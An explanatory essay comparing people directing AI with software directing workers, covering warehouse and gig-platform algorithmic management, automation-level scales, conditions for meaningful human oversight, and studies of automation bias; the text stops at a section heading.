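# When People Direct AI and When AI Directs People: What Each Work Arrangement Does to Oversight

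## What are the two arrangements, and what would real oversight of each require?

AI systems take part in paid work in two broad ways. In a *human-directed arrangement*, a person sets the system's task, decides when it is finished, and accepts or rejects the result. For example, an accountant might ask a chatbot to draft a letter to a client, then rewrite half of it herself. In an *AI-directed arrangement*, a system assigns a person (the *directed worker*) each task, often sets the pace, and records or scores the performance. For example, a courier's phone might show her which parcel to collect next and how long she has to do it.

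Researchers call the second arrangement *algorithmic management*, meaning the use of software to do managers' work, such as assigning, monitoring, evaluating or disciplining staff. It is older than current language models, and some of the software is quite simple. *Algorithmic Management* (Wood, 2021) traces the term to a 2015 study of ride-hailing drivers.

In both arrangements the system will sometimes be wrong, and the person who has to notice and do something about it is the *overseer*. The overseer may be the system's user, a supervisor, or a person who reviews appeals.

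### One warehouse, two ways round

Suppose Ana plans the morning shift at a household-goods warehouse. She asks an AI system for a picking plan, which is the order in which her staff will fetch 1,400 items from the shelves. Within a minute, it returns a plan that routes two trolleys through aisle 9, where the lights are off for electrical work, so she moves those items to the afternoon. The plan also puts paint tins on top of lampshades. She asks for another version, decides the first was better, and fixes the paint problem by hand. Her staff start picking only after she accepts the plan.

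Now suppose the company drops the planning step, and the software sends each picker one item at a time. Ben's scanner shows a shelf in aisle 9 and a countdown of 55 seconds. The aisle is dark and there is tape across it. His scanner has buttons for missing and damaged items, but none for an aisle without lights. Ben presses "missing", which is false, and the next item is also in aisle 9. By ten o'clock his rate is below target, and the supervisor looking at that number is in an office and has never heard of the electrician.

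Ben and Ana are invented, but similar scanners exist. Wood describes studies of Amazon warehouses in Italy and Britain in which a handheld device shows the picker an item, plans the route to it and sets a time limit, usually around a minute.

Ana's pickers also follow a plan that software drafted, but a person has read it, and the pickers can tell that person about aisle 9.

### Four questions inside "who is in charge"

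Asking who is in charge of these two shifts gives a muddled answer because it combines four questions: who sets the goal, who chooses the next task, who sets the pace, and who judges the result. Ana does more or less all four, within her manager's targets. For Ben, software chooses the task, sets the pace and scores the result, but people in the company set the goal that orders should leave by five o'clock. People also decided to put a countdown on the scanner.

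Wood separates the cases by what managers still have to do. Software only assists managers as long as they must continuously use their own judgement to review, ignore or overrule it. It becomes algorithmic management when it directs, evaluates and disciplines workers all at once, and managers mainly respond when the system prompts them or step in when they choose. He also describes a third case, full automation, in which managers could not intervene, but in 2021 he thought that was a long way off.

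Many jobs mix the two arrangements. *From Tool to Agent* (Lee, Lee and Mutlu, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who use AI systems at work, and sorts those systems into assistants, arbiters and managers. One interviewee, a recruiting director, was formally free to reject the system's recommendations, but his team usually followed them, and anyone who disagreed had to explain why. "Choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending," he said. He still judges the result, but he now starts from the system's recommendation instead of his own.

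Pace can change a job just as much. In his December 2025 speech *The Reverse Centaur's Guide to Criticizing AI*, the science fiction writer and technology industry critic Cory Doctorow imagines a hospital where each radiologist reads about 100 X-rays a day. The hospital buys an AI tool that offers a second opinion, and radiologists look again whenever it suggests they missed a tumour, even if that means they read only 98. Doctorow would be delighted with that, but he expects a sales pitch in which the hospital dismisses nine in ten of its radiologists and has the rest oversee the AI's diagnoses at superhuman speed and sign every one.

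| Job | Who sets the goal | Who chooses the next task | Who sets the pace | Who judges the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, planning with AI | Ana, within her manager's targets | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| Ben, picking by scanner | The company | Software | Software | Software scores him; a supervisor acts on the score |
| Radiologist signing AI diagnoses at speed | The hospital | The queue of AI diagnoses | The hospital and the AI's output | The radiologist, at least on paper |

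Doctorow calls the overloaded radiologist a *reverse centaur*. He borrows from automation theory, where a centaur is a person assisted by a machine, like a human head on a tireless body. Someone driving a car or using autocomplete is a centaur. A reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. His first example is an Amazon delivery driver, who is there because the van can't carry a parcel to the porch. The cab is full of cameras that watch the driver's eyes and mouth.

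So "reverse centaur" covers both people who work at a pace set by machines and people whose job is to check machines. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox*, Doctorow gives an example of the second kind, a freelance writer whose byline appeared throughout a 64-page newspaper supplement that recommended nonexistent books. Doctorow thinks nobody could have produced that much alone without AI, and that the writer's real job was to take the blame for its mistakes. He uses himself as the contrasting example of a centaur, because he ran a transcription model over 30 hours of podcasts to find a half-remembered quotation, then checked it against the audio.

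For Doctorow, the difference lies in who chose: *Cory Doctorow’s The Reverse Centaur’s Guide to Life After AI* (Solove, 2026) quotes a passage from his 2026 book in which the happy users are those who decided for themselves where, when and how to use the tools. That may well be the right distinction for judging whether a job is bearable, but for oversight it groups together two people in very different positions. The radiologist's job is to check the AI, and a slower schedule might be most of what she needs. The delivery driver has no checking role, so a slower schedule would give him a better day without giving him any say over the system.

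### Scales of automation, and who is missing from them

Engineers have long graded how work is divided between people and machines. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting AI agents by risk, traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea equipment remotely. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined the scale in 2000, and Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019) reprints their version. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, and at level 5 it carries out that suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 the human has a limited time to veto. At level 7 the computer acts first and informs the human afterwards, and at level 10 it decides everything and ignores the human.

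Ana's picking plan sits at level 4 or 5. Ben's job is harder to place. Parasuraman and colleagues distinguish four functions that a machine can take over, which are gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Rated separately, choosing is near the top of the scale in Ben's job, and carrying out is near the bottom because Ben does the walking and lifting. Their model can represent this split, but it doesn't include the countdown or the score. In its ten levels, the computer advises, informs, waits for or ignores the human, but never directs the human's work.

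A simpler scale from 1995, by Endsley and Kiris, has five modes and shows the gap more clearly. In two of them, the human decides and acts, with or without suggestions. In the other three, the system decides and acts while the human agrees, can veto, or does nothing. None of the five covers the AI-directed arrangement, in which the system decides and the human acts.

The best-known recent successor, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), covers *AI agents*, systems that carry out many steps towards a goal with tools such as a web browser. It defines five levels by the user's role and illustrates each with the same request, for a report on the economic impact of generative AI. An *operator* does the planning and calls on the agent for help, such as summarising an article. A *collaborator* shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over its part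 at any time. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads, and can pause it and ask for changes but may have no way to take over. An *approver* hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a password or sign-off on a consequential step. An *observer* can only read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design choice, separate from how capable the agent is. Designers can still require a very capable agent to ask before every step. The same applies to warehouses, where a company can use good routing software without leaving out Ana.

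The problem is the word "user", which Feng and colleagues define as whoever issues the initial request for the agent's services. Ben never requested anything. The user of his scanner system is presumably the operations manager who switched it on and is now an approver or an observer. The manager's role therefore determines the autonomy level, regardless of whether the pickers can refuse an item. The definition also allows the user to be another AI system, so it could be stretched to make the software the user, since it issues the requests, and Ben the agent.

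This isn't a fault in a framework meant for people who design agents, but it matters once organisations use the levels to decide how much control a system needs. *ARC* does this when it adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. An agent can have the same autonomy level whether it is moving files or directing people. Lee and colleagues object more broadly that such frameworks centre on the agent and its immediate user, whereas in a workplace the person dealing with the system often didn't choose its level of autonomy and may not benefit from it.

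### What it takes to oversee a system

Comparing the two arrangements requires holding both to the same three tests: whether anyone can understand what the system is doing and stop it, whether anyone catches its errors, and whether someone with real authority answers for the result. A workplace can pass one test and fail another. Ben catches the error immediately but can't stop anything, while Ana would still have had the power to stop the plan even if she had overlooked aisle 9.

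Passing them takes more than having a person nearby. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that a person oversees a system effectively only under four conditions:

- Causal power: she can actually change what the system does or what follows from it.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to see the risk and what would reduce it.
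- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and follow through. Somebody who watches a fleet of self-driving cars may fail here simply because the job is so dull that the mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk.

Under the first condition, they warn about "pseudo-options", which only seem to give the person influence, such as a stop button that doesn't work. Ben's "missing" button is nearly one too, since it records something untrue and sends him back to the same aisle.

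They also argue that the first three conditions together are enough to make a person morally responsible, which ties the test of accountability to the other two. *Don't blame me* (2026) reports that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to the crash than those who had one. Naming such a person as the responsible human does not give her knowledge or control.

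In everyday terms, *meaningful oversight* needs someone who has the information, time, competence and authority to change the outcome, and who can use them without being punished. Punishment isn't listed separately among the four conditions, but it clearly affects whether a person can follow through. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) comes closer to covering it. Its list includes the overseer's willingness to act and the effort, delay and expense of stepping in, an expense Ben would bear through his own rate.

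The opposite is *nominal review*, a formal sign-off that rarely or never changes what the system decided. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person who only rubber-stamps decisions is in the loop but provides no meaningful oversight. Its definition requires an overseer to be systematically prepared for the role and in a position to monitor and intervene. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) similarly reads the European Union's AI Act as requiring someone who can override the system by departing from, reversing or stopping what it has ordered.

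Even a well-placed overseer can fail through *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence that it is wrong. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the output "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that they rely on it instead of looking carefully themselves. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee ligament tears from MRI scans. The study attributed 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance to automation bias.

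Ana is exposed to this every morning. Ben doesn't have this problem when he stands in front of the dark aisle, because he knows the instruction is wrong. If he ducks under the tape anyway, it will be because of the countdown. A log would record both cases the same way, as a system proposing something and a human going along with it, but training Ben to be more sceptical of his scanner wouldn't help.

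### Where the overseer stands

In the human-directed arrangement, the user is normally also the overseer. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as a burden that is growing with AI agents. The same person pursues her own goal, grants permissions, checks accuracy and tries to foresee harm, often faster than she can read. Still, Ana can act on whatever she notices, because she has both the knowledge and the authority.

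In the AI-directed arrangement, the worker who sees the errors, often by encountering them on the job, is usually not the formal overseer. Wood found that, at a minimum, human managers can review and overrule algorithmic disciplinary decisions, and that food delivery platforms employed dispatchers to watch orders in real time and sort out problems. But much of the information these overseers receive is the system's own record, which in Ben's case shows only two missing items and a slow picker. Before anyone can correct the system, Ben's news about aisle 9 has to reach someone with the authority to change the routing, and that person has to believe him over the data.

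The people in a warehouse can therefore meet Sterz and colleagues' four conditions between them and still not include an effective overseer, because no single person meets them all. How bad this is depends on how far apart those people work. A supervisor who walks the floor at nine will see the tape and can take the aisle out of the system before Ben's rate changes. A supervisor who covers three sites from a dashboard will see that a lot of stock appears to be missing, but won't know why.

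## How does software assign, pace and judge human work?

By the time Ben's scanner shows aisle 9, software and managers have already made several decisions that he can't see, and his next few scans will feed into several more. A person could change the outcome at nearly every step, but who that person is and how much they know vary a lot from step to step.

### From a customer's order to a written warning

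A warehouse system typically holds incoming orders and releases them to the floor in batches or in a steady stream, timed so that each parcel is ready before its lorry leaves. An operations manager can hold an order back or change the priorities, and a dashboard shows her the whole backlog. Ben sees none of this, so he doesn't know whether the item he is fetching leaves in twenty minutes or tomorrow.

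The software then divides the released items among the pickers and arranges each picker's share to limit walking. A floor supervisor can usually move Ben to another zone, and someone with the right access can block an aisle so the software routes everyone around it. Only an engineer can change the routing rules, and engineers are rarely on the floor.

Ben's scanner gives him instructions one item at a time, and the next appears once he has scanned the shelf and the item. He had 55 seconds to fetch his item from aisle 9. In Amazon's robotics buildings, machines bring the shelves to the picker and the pace is far higher. Workers there told the majority staff of the US Senate HELP Committee, which investigated the company's warehouses in 2023 and 2024, that Amazon expected them to pick as many as 450 items an hour, or one every eight seconds. At one type of packing station the figure was 600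 packages an hour. No supervisor could review individual instructions at that speed, so people have to exercise control by setting the rules beforehand or checking the records afterwards.

Those records come from the scans, which are time-stamped. The committee's staff list three measures that Amazon computes for workers with a computer at their station. The *rate* is the number of tasks per hour, *takt time* is how long each task takes, and *time off task*, also called unknown idle time, is how long the worker has been inactive. Suppose one picker takes 50 seconds per item and never stops, while another takes 40 seconds but loses 12 minutes to a jammed conveyor. Both finish the hour with 72 items, so a manager who looks only at the rate can't tell them apart.

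Supervisors can often see more than the rate. Wolters Kluwer's *Minimised work surveillance exists under the GDPR*, an analysis of a French case against Amazon, lists the data supervisors received from scanners, including the worker's latest error, the time of each scan, the number of items in the last hour and any interruptions. Supervisors could use this data to find the 12-minute gap, but they couldn't tell from it that the conveyor had jammed.

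The company also sets a target for the rate, and workers may not know how. PressProgress' *Leaked Documents Show How Amazon’s Automated Systems Force Canadian Workers to Scan* describes an internal Amazon guide that sets the expected level so that 75% of workers perform at or above it, which leaves a quarter below it when it is set. If all 100 pickers in a building speed up by a tenth, and managers then set a new target by the same rule, the target rises by a tenth and 25 pickers are below it again. Human Resources Online's *Amazon uses AI to evaluate and sack warehouse workers* reports Amazon's 2019 defence that it changed rates only when more than 75% of workers were meeting them, a condition that would slow such increases but not stop them.

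The Canadian guide also makes the bottom 5% of workers eligible for "quality corrective action", so some workers are eligible however good everyone's work is. The process begins with written warnings. The third warning is final, and after it the case can "progress to termination".

One picker told PressProgress that his trainer suggested trying for 300 items an hour, then 350, and said the rate was 400. He later heard it was 450. He also said that often only one or two people reached the target, which is hard to reconcile with a threshold that three-quarters of the staff are supposed to meet. Supervisors may quote a higher number than the one that triggers a warning, but he doesn't know which number could get him fired.

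### What counts as idle

Time off task is the measure most likely to start a conversation between a manager and a worker. In France, Amazon's system flags a scanner that has been inactive for more than ten minutes during certain tasks. Amazon defended the flag as a way to detect supply chain failures. Dave Clark, then head of the company's consumer business, made a similar argument to American staff in June 2021. He wrote in *Update on our vision to be Earth's Best Employer* that the metric was mainly meant to reveal problems with tools, and only secondarily to find under-performing employees. He listed mechanical failures and talking to a manager among the innocent reasons for time off task.

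Privacy International's *Amazon tracks warehouse workers' "time off task"* summarises documents from a labour dispute at a warehouse on Staten Island, New York. According to the documents, managers had to find the person with the most time off task, ask about each gap, including time in the bathroom, and discipline the person when appropriate. A 2021 newspaper investigation, archived in the AI Incident Database, reported that the system treated the worker as at fault by default when productivity fell.

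Both descriptions could be accurate. A manager who sees a long gap may look for a broken conveyor or ask the worker about a toilet break, depending on the company's instructions. This conversation is probably Ben's best chance to mention aisle 9, though he would be offering it as an excuse for his own record.

The French regulator held three of Amazon's indicators illegal, including the ten-minute flag for idle time, and fined the company €32 million, according to *Employee monitoring*, a notice from the EDPB, the board of European privacy regulators. The second indicator covered short periods without scanning. The third, called the "stow machine gun", signals an error when a worker storing goods scans two items within 1.25 seconds, so workers can be flagged for going too fast as well as too slowly.

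France's highest administrative court disagreed and accepted all three indicators on 23 December 2025. PPC Land's *France slashes Amazon's GDPR fine from €32M to €15M over warehouse monitoring* reports that the court left a smaller fine in place, chiefly because Amazon had stored the data for 31 days without showing why it needed to. Amazon had already said it would retire the scan-speed indicator.

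### The Baltimore letter

The most detailed public account of the last step, from a bad score to a dismissal, comes from one of Amazon's lawyers. On 4 September 2018 she wrote to the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' organising rights, about a complaint from a man the company had dismissed. The technology site The Verge obtained the letter, and its article *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate employees* (Lecher, 2019) described "hundreds" of dismissals for missing productivity quotas at one Baltimore warehouse between August 2017 and September 2018.

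A company spokesperson put the number of full-time workers dismissed at roughly 300. Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*, which excerpts the article, puts the site's workforce at about 2,500, so the dismissals equalled 12% of the workforce over some 13 months. An individual worker's risk of dismissal was probably lower, because turnover means that more than 2,500 people will have worked there during that period.

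CBS News' *Amazon under fire for software that recommends firing workers* quotes the letter as stating that the system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". But according to *Amazon denies report that it fires workers by robot*, from the Seattle public radio station KUOW, the same letter also described managers going out daily to ask about absences, and they could stop a warning if the worker's answer satisfied them. After several warnings, according to the letter, the system automatically fired the worker.

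Amazon told reporters it was "absolutely not true" that an automatic system dismissed people. The company said that the lawyer had made a mistake, that it was trying to correct the record with the board, and that supervisors could override the process.

The two versions are closer than the headlines suggested. In both, software produces the warning and a manager can stop it. Neither makes clear whether a dismissal needed a manager's approval or went ahead unless a manager objected. On the ten-level automation scale, approval is level 5 and veto is level 6. The difference is large for a supervisor with 100 pickers and no time to review dismissals, because a worker whose case she never reviews keeps the job at level 5 but loses it at level 6.

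Neither KUOW nor CBS News reports how often supervisors overrode the system. Without that count, Amazon's reply doesn't show whether oversight was meaningful or nominal, because managers could have been able to override the system whether they cancelled half of all warnings or none.

Amazon changed its idle-time measure in 2021. According to Insurance Journal's *Amazon to Overhaul Warehouse Worker Metric Cited in Injuries* (2021), employees who reached a certain threshold of time off task had until then received warnings and could lose their jobs. Clark announced that the company would average the measure over a longer period to get "more signal and less noise", but didn't say how long. Averaging helps workers who have one bad day. A 40-minute breakdown takes up about 8% of an eight-hour shift but less than 2% of five such shifts, so it is less likely to push a worker over a threshold. It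 doesn't help someone whose station breaks down every day. The change also doesn't affect who decides what happens to workers who cross the threshold.

The committee's staff found that Amazon was still using rate, takt time and time off task in 2024. Amazon has told the staff and the public that it doesn't require workers to meet specific speeds or targets, and has also said it has no "fixed quotas". The staff called this wordplay, citing a January 2020 letter in which Amazon denied having quotas but described "target performance expectations" in detail. They acknowledged that little is fixed, because expectations vary with the building, the season and the flow of packages. Workers may find a changing target harder to challenge than a fixed one.

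### How a platform hands out a trip

A ride-hailing or delivery platform runs a similar chain without a warehouse around it. Its workers are spread across a city and may never meet anyone from the company. The details differ between companies and countries and change often, but a typical sequence looks like this:

| Step | What the software does | Who could change it | What that person sees | What the driver sees |
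|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Picks a driver for each request, largely by location and expected travel time | Engineers who write the rules; on some delivery platforms, a dispatcher | Citywide waiting times; for a dispatcher, live orders | Nothing until an offer arrives |
| Offer | Shows one job with a countdown of some seconds, then passes it on | The driver, by declining; product staff, who set the countdown | How often drivers accept | The pick-up point, usually the pay, sometimes the destination |
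| Pricing | Sets the customer's price and the driver's pay, often raising them when demand is high | The company's pricing staff | Supply and demand by area | The amount, but not the full calculation |
| Scoring | Averages customers' ratings and counts accepted and cancelled jobs | Support staff, who may remove an unfair rating | The trip record and any complaint | Her own averages, seldom a customer's reasons |
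| Deactivation | Flags or suspends an account after a low score, a complaint or suspected fraud | A reviewer, if one looks at the case | Mostly the platform's own records | A notice, often with only a general reason |

Unlike Ben, the driver can decline a job, but the software counts her refusals. If she declines 6 out of 20 offers, her acceptance rate is 70%, and she loses the bonus on a platform that reserves it for drivers above 80%. She may have declined because the pick-up point was across a closed bridge, which the platform needs to know, but her acceptance rate falls just as it would if she had disliked the fare.

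Platforms that use ratings give customers part of the supervisor's job. *Unveiling ‘Algorithm Governance’* describes how platforms assess workers through reputation systems that rank them. A few low ratings can pull a worker's average below a platform's cutoff. Suppose a platform reviews any driver whose average falls below 4.6, and a driver has 50 ratings. If 44 customers give her five stars and six give her one, her average is 4.52, so she is reviewed even though 88% of her passengers gave her the top mark. Those six customers may have been angry about traffic or the price, and they probably didn't think of their ratings as a performance review.

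*Deactivation* means that a platform suspends or closes a worker's account, which ends access to work. *Understanding Algorithmic Control in the Gig Economy* (2022) notes that platforms can track, evaluate and sanction workers continuously, automatically and in real time. In the Canadian warehouse guide, a worker gets several warnings before termination and keeps earning in the meantime. A platform can instead suspend a driver before reviewing her case, so she loses income during the review even if a human manager then overrules the suspension.

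### Six mechanisms of control

Warehouses and platforms clearly share a good deal of machinery. Kellogg, Valentine and Christin (2020), in *Algorithms at Work*, reviewed research from several disciplines and identified six mechanisms through which employers use algorithms to control workers. They built on a 1979 theory by Richard Edwards, in which managers bring in technology to get more value out of labour, and workers resist. Two mechanisms direct the work, two evaluate it and two discipline the worker:

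- Restricting limits what the worker can see or do. Ben gets one item at a time and has no button for a dark aisle.
- Recommending steers a choice that the worker still formally has. A map that colours the busy parts of town tells a driver where to wait, but she can stay where she is.
- Recording captures what the worker does, through scans, location data or time stamps.
- Rating turns records and other people's opinions into a score.
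- Replacing removes a worker who scores badly and brings in someone else. On a platform with plenty of drivers, the substitute may already be online.
- Rewarding gives high scorers more pay, better jobs or simply encouragement.

Software can encourage workers through games. PressProgress reports that Amazon's Canadian warehouses added games called MissionRacer and Dragon Duel to the picking stations, where progress depended on the number of items picked. One worker said that people mostly left the games on the start screen.

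Some of these mechanisms are easier for workers to oversee than others. A driver can see a recommendation, so she can compare the map with what she knows about that evening's football match. Restrictions are harder to oversee because a worker can't question an option the software never showed her. Ratings fall in between, because a driver can see her average and sense that it is unfair but may not be able to show which trip caused it.

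Most systems combine several of the six. Software that only recommended deliveries would have little control over a courier, but a recommendation becomes close to an order once the software also records refusals and reserves good shifts for couriers who accept. This is one reason a list of a system's features can give a poor idea of how much choice its workers have.

### How common these systems are

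Estimates of how many firms use software to manage workers depend heavily on what researchers count. A survey published in 2025 by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, asked more than 6,000 mid-level managers in France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Japan and the United States about 15 uses of software for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firm had at least one such tool, compared with an average of 79% in the four European countries and 40% in Japan.

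These figures are high partly because the definition is wide. It includes software without any AI, and even the collection of data about workers that nobody processes. A firm can qualify by using software to allocate schedules or monitor work time, without anything like Ben's scanner. In the European countries, 69% of firms had tools to instruct workers and 67% had tools to monitor them, but only 35% had tools to evaluate them. Across all six countries, 14% of firms used software to sanction poor performance and 23% used it to reward good performance. Adoption was much higher in American firms, averaging 90% across all three types of tool, and more than three-quarters of American managers reported ten or more of the 15 tools.

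EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports a lower number from a newer poll, a Flash Eurobarometer (one of the EU's regular opinion surveys) published on 14 October 2026. It found that 42% of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU use AI or algorithmic management, and that another 21% plan to. The most common use, at 47%, was customer service, which has little to do with managing staff. The figures for particular uses are presumably shares of the companies that use these systems, since 47% is more than the 42% that use any of them. If so, about 15% of all the companies surveyed use the systems to monitor performance (36% of users), and about 13% use them for logistics, planning and staff scheduling (30% of users).

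Using AI at all is easily confused with using it for staffing decisions. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026), a commentary on the same poll, appeared under a line contrasting the 49% of employers who distrust AI for staffing decisions with the 42% who "already use it". Some of the 42% may only have a chatbot that answers customers.

Surveys of workers count people instead of firms. The European Commission's *Survey results show one in three EU workers use AI tools* (2025) covers more than 70,000 workers in all 27 member states, 37% of whom said their employer used AI or other tools to monitor working hours. Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector* (2026) draws on a survey of over 36,600 interviews, mostly or wholly face to face, across 35 countries. It counts workers who say that a computer program does a given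 management task to a large or some extent. This comes closer to measuring who directs whom, but workers can report only the software they know about, which would include Ben's scanner but might not include a program that scores the tone of an office worker's emails.

In the Eurobarometer, respondents at 90% of the companies said that people make the decisions, and only 2% of decisions were reported as fully automated. These figures come from employers and don't show how closely anyone examined the decisions. Amazon said that people made the decisions in Baltimore too. In the OECD survey, 27% of the managers who used these tools said that the logic of a decision or recommendation was impossible to follow.

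### The case for the software

Firms have some benign reasons for wanting such systems, the most obvious being coordination. A platform has to match thousands of customers and drivers who move around while they wait, and human dispatchers could not work out every pairing in seconds. A large warehouse has a similar problem with items, trolleys and departing lorries. *Understanding Algorithmic Control in the Gig Economy* summarises the expected benefits for employers as more efficient decisions and coordination, along with organisational learning.

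Another attraction of software is that it can apply the same rules to everybody, while a supervisor may give her friends the light parcels or enforce the lateness rule only when she is in a bad mood. In the OECD survey, 60% of managers using the tools said their own decisions had improved, and the OECD suggests that workers may benefit from greater consistency and objectivity. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. These are managers' impressions of their own decisions, so they are weak evidence of whether the decisions improved or became less biased.

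Consistency also spreads errors more widely. If the software wrongly lists aisle 9 as open, it sends every picker there, whereas a careless supervisor would have misdirected only her own team. But a single correction fixes the error for everyone, provided that somebody with access hears about it.

Some workers may prefer software to a human boss because they are glad to escape human discretion. A driver can log off at three to collect her daughter without asking permission, and she may have got the work without an interview, where someone might have disliked her accent. A warehouse picker who has worked under a bully might welcome a scanner that only shows the next item to pick.

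The evidence that workers hold this preference is weaker than the argument for it. *Understanding Algorithmic Control in the Gig Economy* cites research by Wiener and colleagues in which gig workers did not regard algorithmic control as universally bad, but that doesn't show they prefer it. People who hated it may also have left before any researcher could ask them. Clark's post mentions that 94% of the warehouse staff Amazon surveyed would recommend the company as a place to work, but this was the employer's own survey and covered the whole job, including pay. The European Commission's survey found largely positive experiences of AI at work, mainly among people using tools such as chatbots for writing and translation. Those people are in Ana's position, so their answers don't tell us whether Ben would rather have a supervisor.

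## Do people who direct AI catch its mistakes?

Ana has the authority to reject a bad picking plan, but she may not recognise one. Since 2020, researchers have run well over a hundred experiments on people in roughly her position. The participants catch some of a system's mistakes, miss many others, and add their own by overruling the system when it is right.

### Teachers and the wrong mark

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether people check an AI less carefully than they check a colleague. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise that already had a mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise had five answers, and a list showed the teacher which were right. The mark was either too harsh, because the student had four correct answers and deserved 8, or too lenient, because she had one and deserved 2. The researchers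 told a random group of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and told the rest that an AI grading system had. Each teacher then entered the mark she thought the work deserved.

Goulas and colleagues measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be three points off, and one who worked out the mark from the list would be zero points off. When the original mark was harsh, teachers were off by an average of 1.38 points if they thought a colleague had given it and 1.58 points, about 14% more, if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' subject, county, age and other characteristics, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.30 points, or 22% of the colleague average.

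When the marks were lenient, the label made no clear difference. Teachers were 1.93 points off when correcting a colleague and 1.81 when correcting the AI. This estimate is imprecise and doesn't by itself rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. But when the researchers analysed the lenient and harsh versions together, the label's effect differed significantly between them.

The 22% is easy to overinterpret. Teachers who thought they were checking a colleague still left nearly half of the three-point error in place, even though they had a list in front of them showing four right answers out of five. The AI label added a fraction of a point to the error they left. Most of the failure would have happened without any AI, probably because people's judgements shift towards a number they have already seen, which psychologists call anchoring.

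The researchers also asked why teachers let the AI's harsh marks stand. After entering their own mark, teachers rated whoever had given the first one on five qualities, including ability and responsibility. Perceived ability statistically accounted for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh marks, and perceived responsibility for about 47%. The two overlap, so the percentages add up to more than 100%. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, Megalokonomou says that when an AI is strict, "people read that as competence", but they don't give a lenient AI the same credit.

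That is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than for the main result. Teachers who had just left the AI's mark of 5 in place had a reason to rate the AI as able. According to the article, teachers also rated the AI as less able than the colleague in both versions, though the gap was smaller when the mark was harsh. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that they deferred to the AI because it seemed more competent.

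The effect appeared mainly among teachers who were under 51, had postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. Some of the differences between groups are statistically uncertain, but they don't support the hope that people who know technology well will be the best at checking it. On average, the teachers were slightly unwilling to let an AI grade students at all, but this general scepticism didn't protect them much either.

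### Fact-checkers and a confident AI

The teachers in Goulas and colleagues' study saw only wrong marks, so their answers can't show what people do with an AI that is usually right. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a working paper revised in August 2026, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) paid 1,501 American adults to each judge whether 30 statements drawn from Wikipedia were true. Participants saw each statement beside a probability that it was true, produced by GPT-4o, a leading model when the experiment ran in 2024. The researchers had calibrated these probabilities, so about 80% of the statements rated 80% likely were in fact true. Participants could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct verdict, and saw the right answer after every statement.

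They got 73.5% right, and the AI alone would have got 73.3%, but the average combines two opposite results. When the AI put the probability at 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, people were right 62% of the time. When it put the probability below 33% or above 69%, they would have done better by agreeing with it.

Participants also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it gave a 50% chance of being true. They checked less when the AI was confident, but still overruled it too often.

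Agarwal and colleagues concluded that people overruled the AI needlessly mostly because they trusted their own findings too much. Of the statements that participants called definitely false, 29% were true. The researchers estimated that accuracy would rise by 1.7 percentage points if people weighted their own information correctly, but by only 0.1 points if they weighted the AI's correctly.

The reduced effort did less damage. Showing people the AI's estimates cut their effort by roughly a tenth overall, far less than the nearly 40% in Dell'Acqua's experiment with recruiters. This drop in effort made their own evidence noticeably worse only when the AI was confident that a statement was false.

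Professionals can make different mistakes from amateurs. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the AI's reading and their own as independent evidence, though both came partly from the same image. The fact-checking paper's tentative explanation for the difference is that professionals know how good they are but distrust outside advice, while amateurs are open to advice but overrate themselves.

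### Trusting too much and too little

The teachers seem to have trusted AI too much and the fact-checkers too little, but the two studies judged trust against different standards. Goulas and colleagues compared trust in an AI with trust in a colleague when both were wrong. Agarwal and colleagues compared how people used an AI that was right most of the time with the best possible use of it.

One person can easily fail by both standards. Suppose an accountant reviews 100 expense claims that an AI has sorted into valid and invalid, and the AI is right about 90 of them. She overrules it on 12 claims where it was right and four where it was wrong. She ends up with 82 correct decisions, but would have had 90 if she had accepted all the AI's answers without checking them. She has made too little use of the AI and also missed six of its ten mistakes.

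Spending less time on a claim doesn't prevent this. She may spend 20 seconds instead of 40 because the AI seems sure, but still notice one odd-looking receipt and give it more weight than everything the AI took into account.

A count of overrides can't show whether a review was any good, though her manager, seeing 16, would probably conclude that she was checking carefully. Even if the Baltimore dispute had included a count, somebody would still have had to find out which overrides were right.

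### What the person adds

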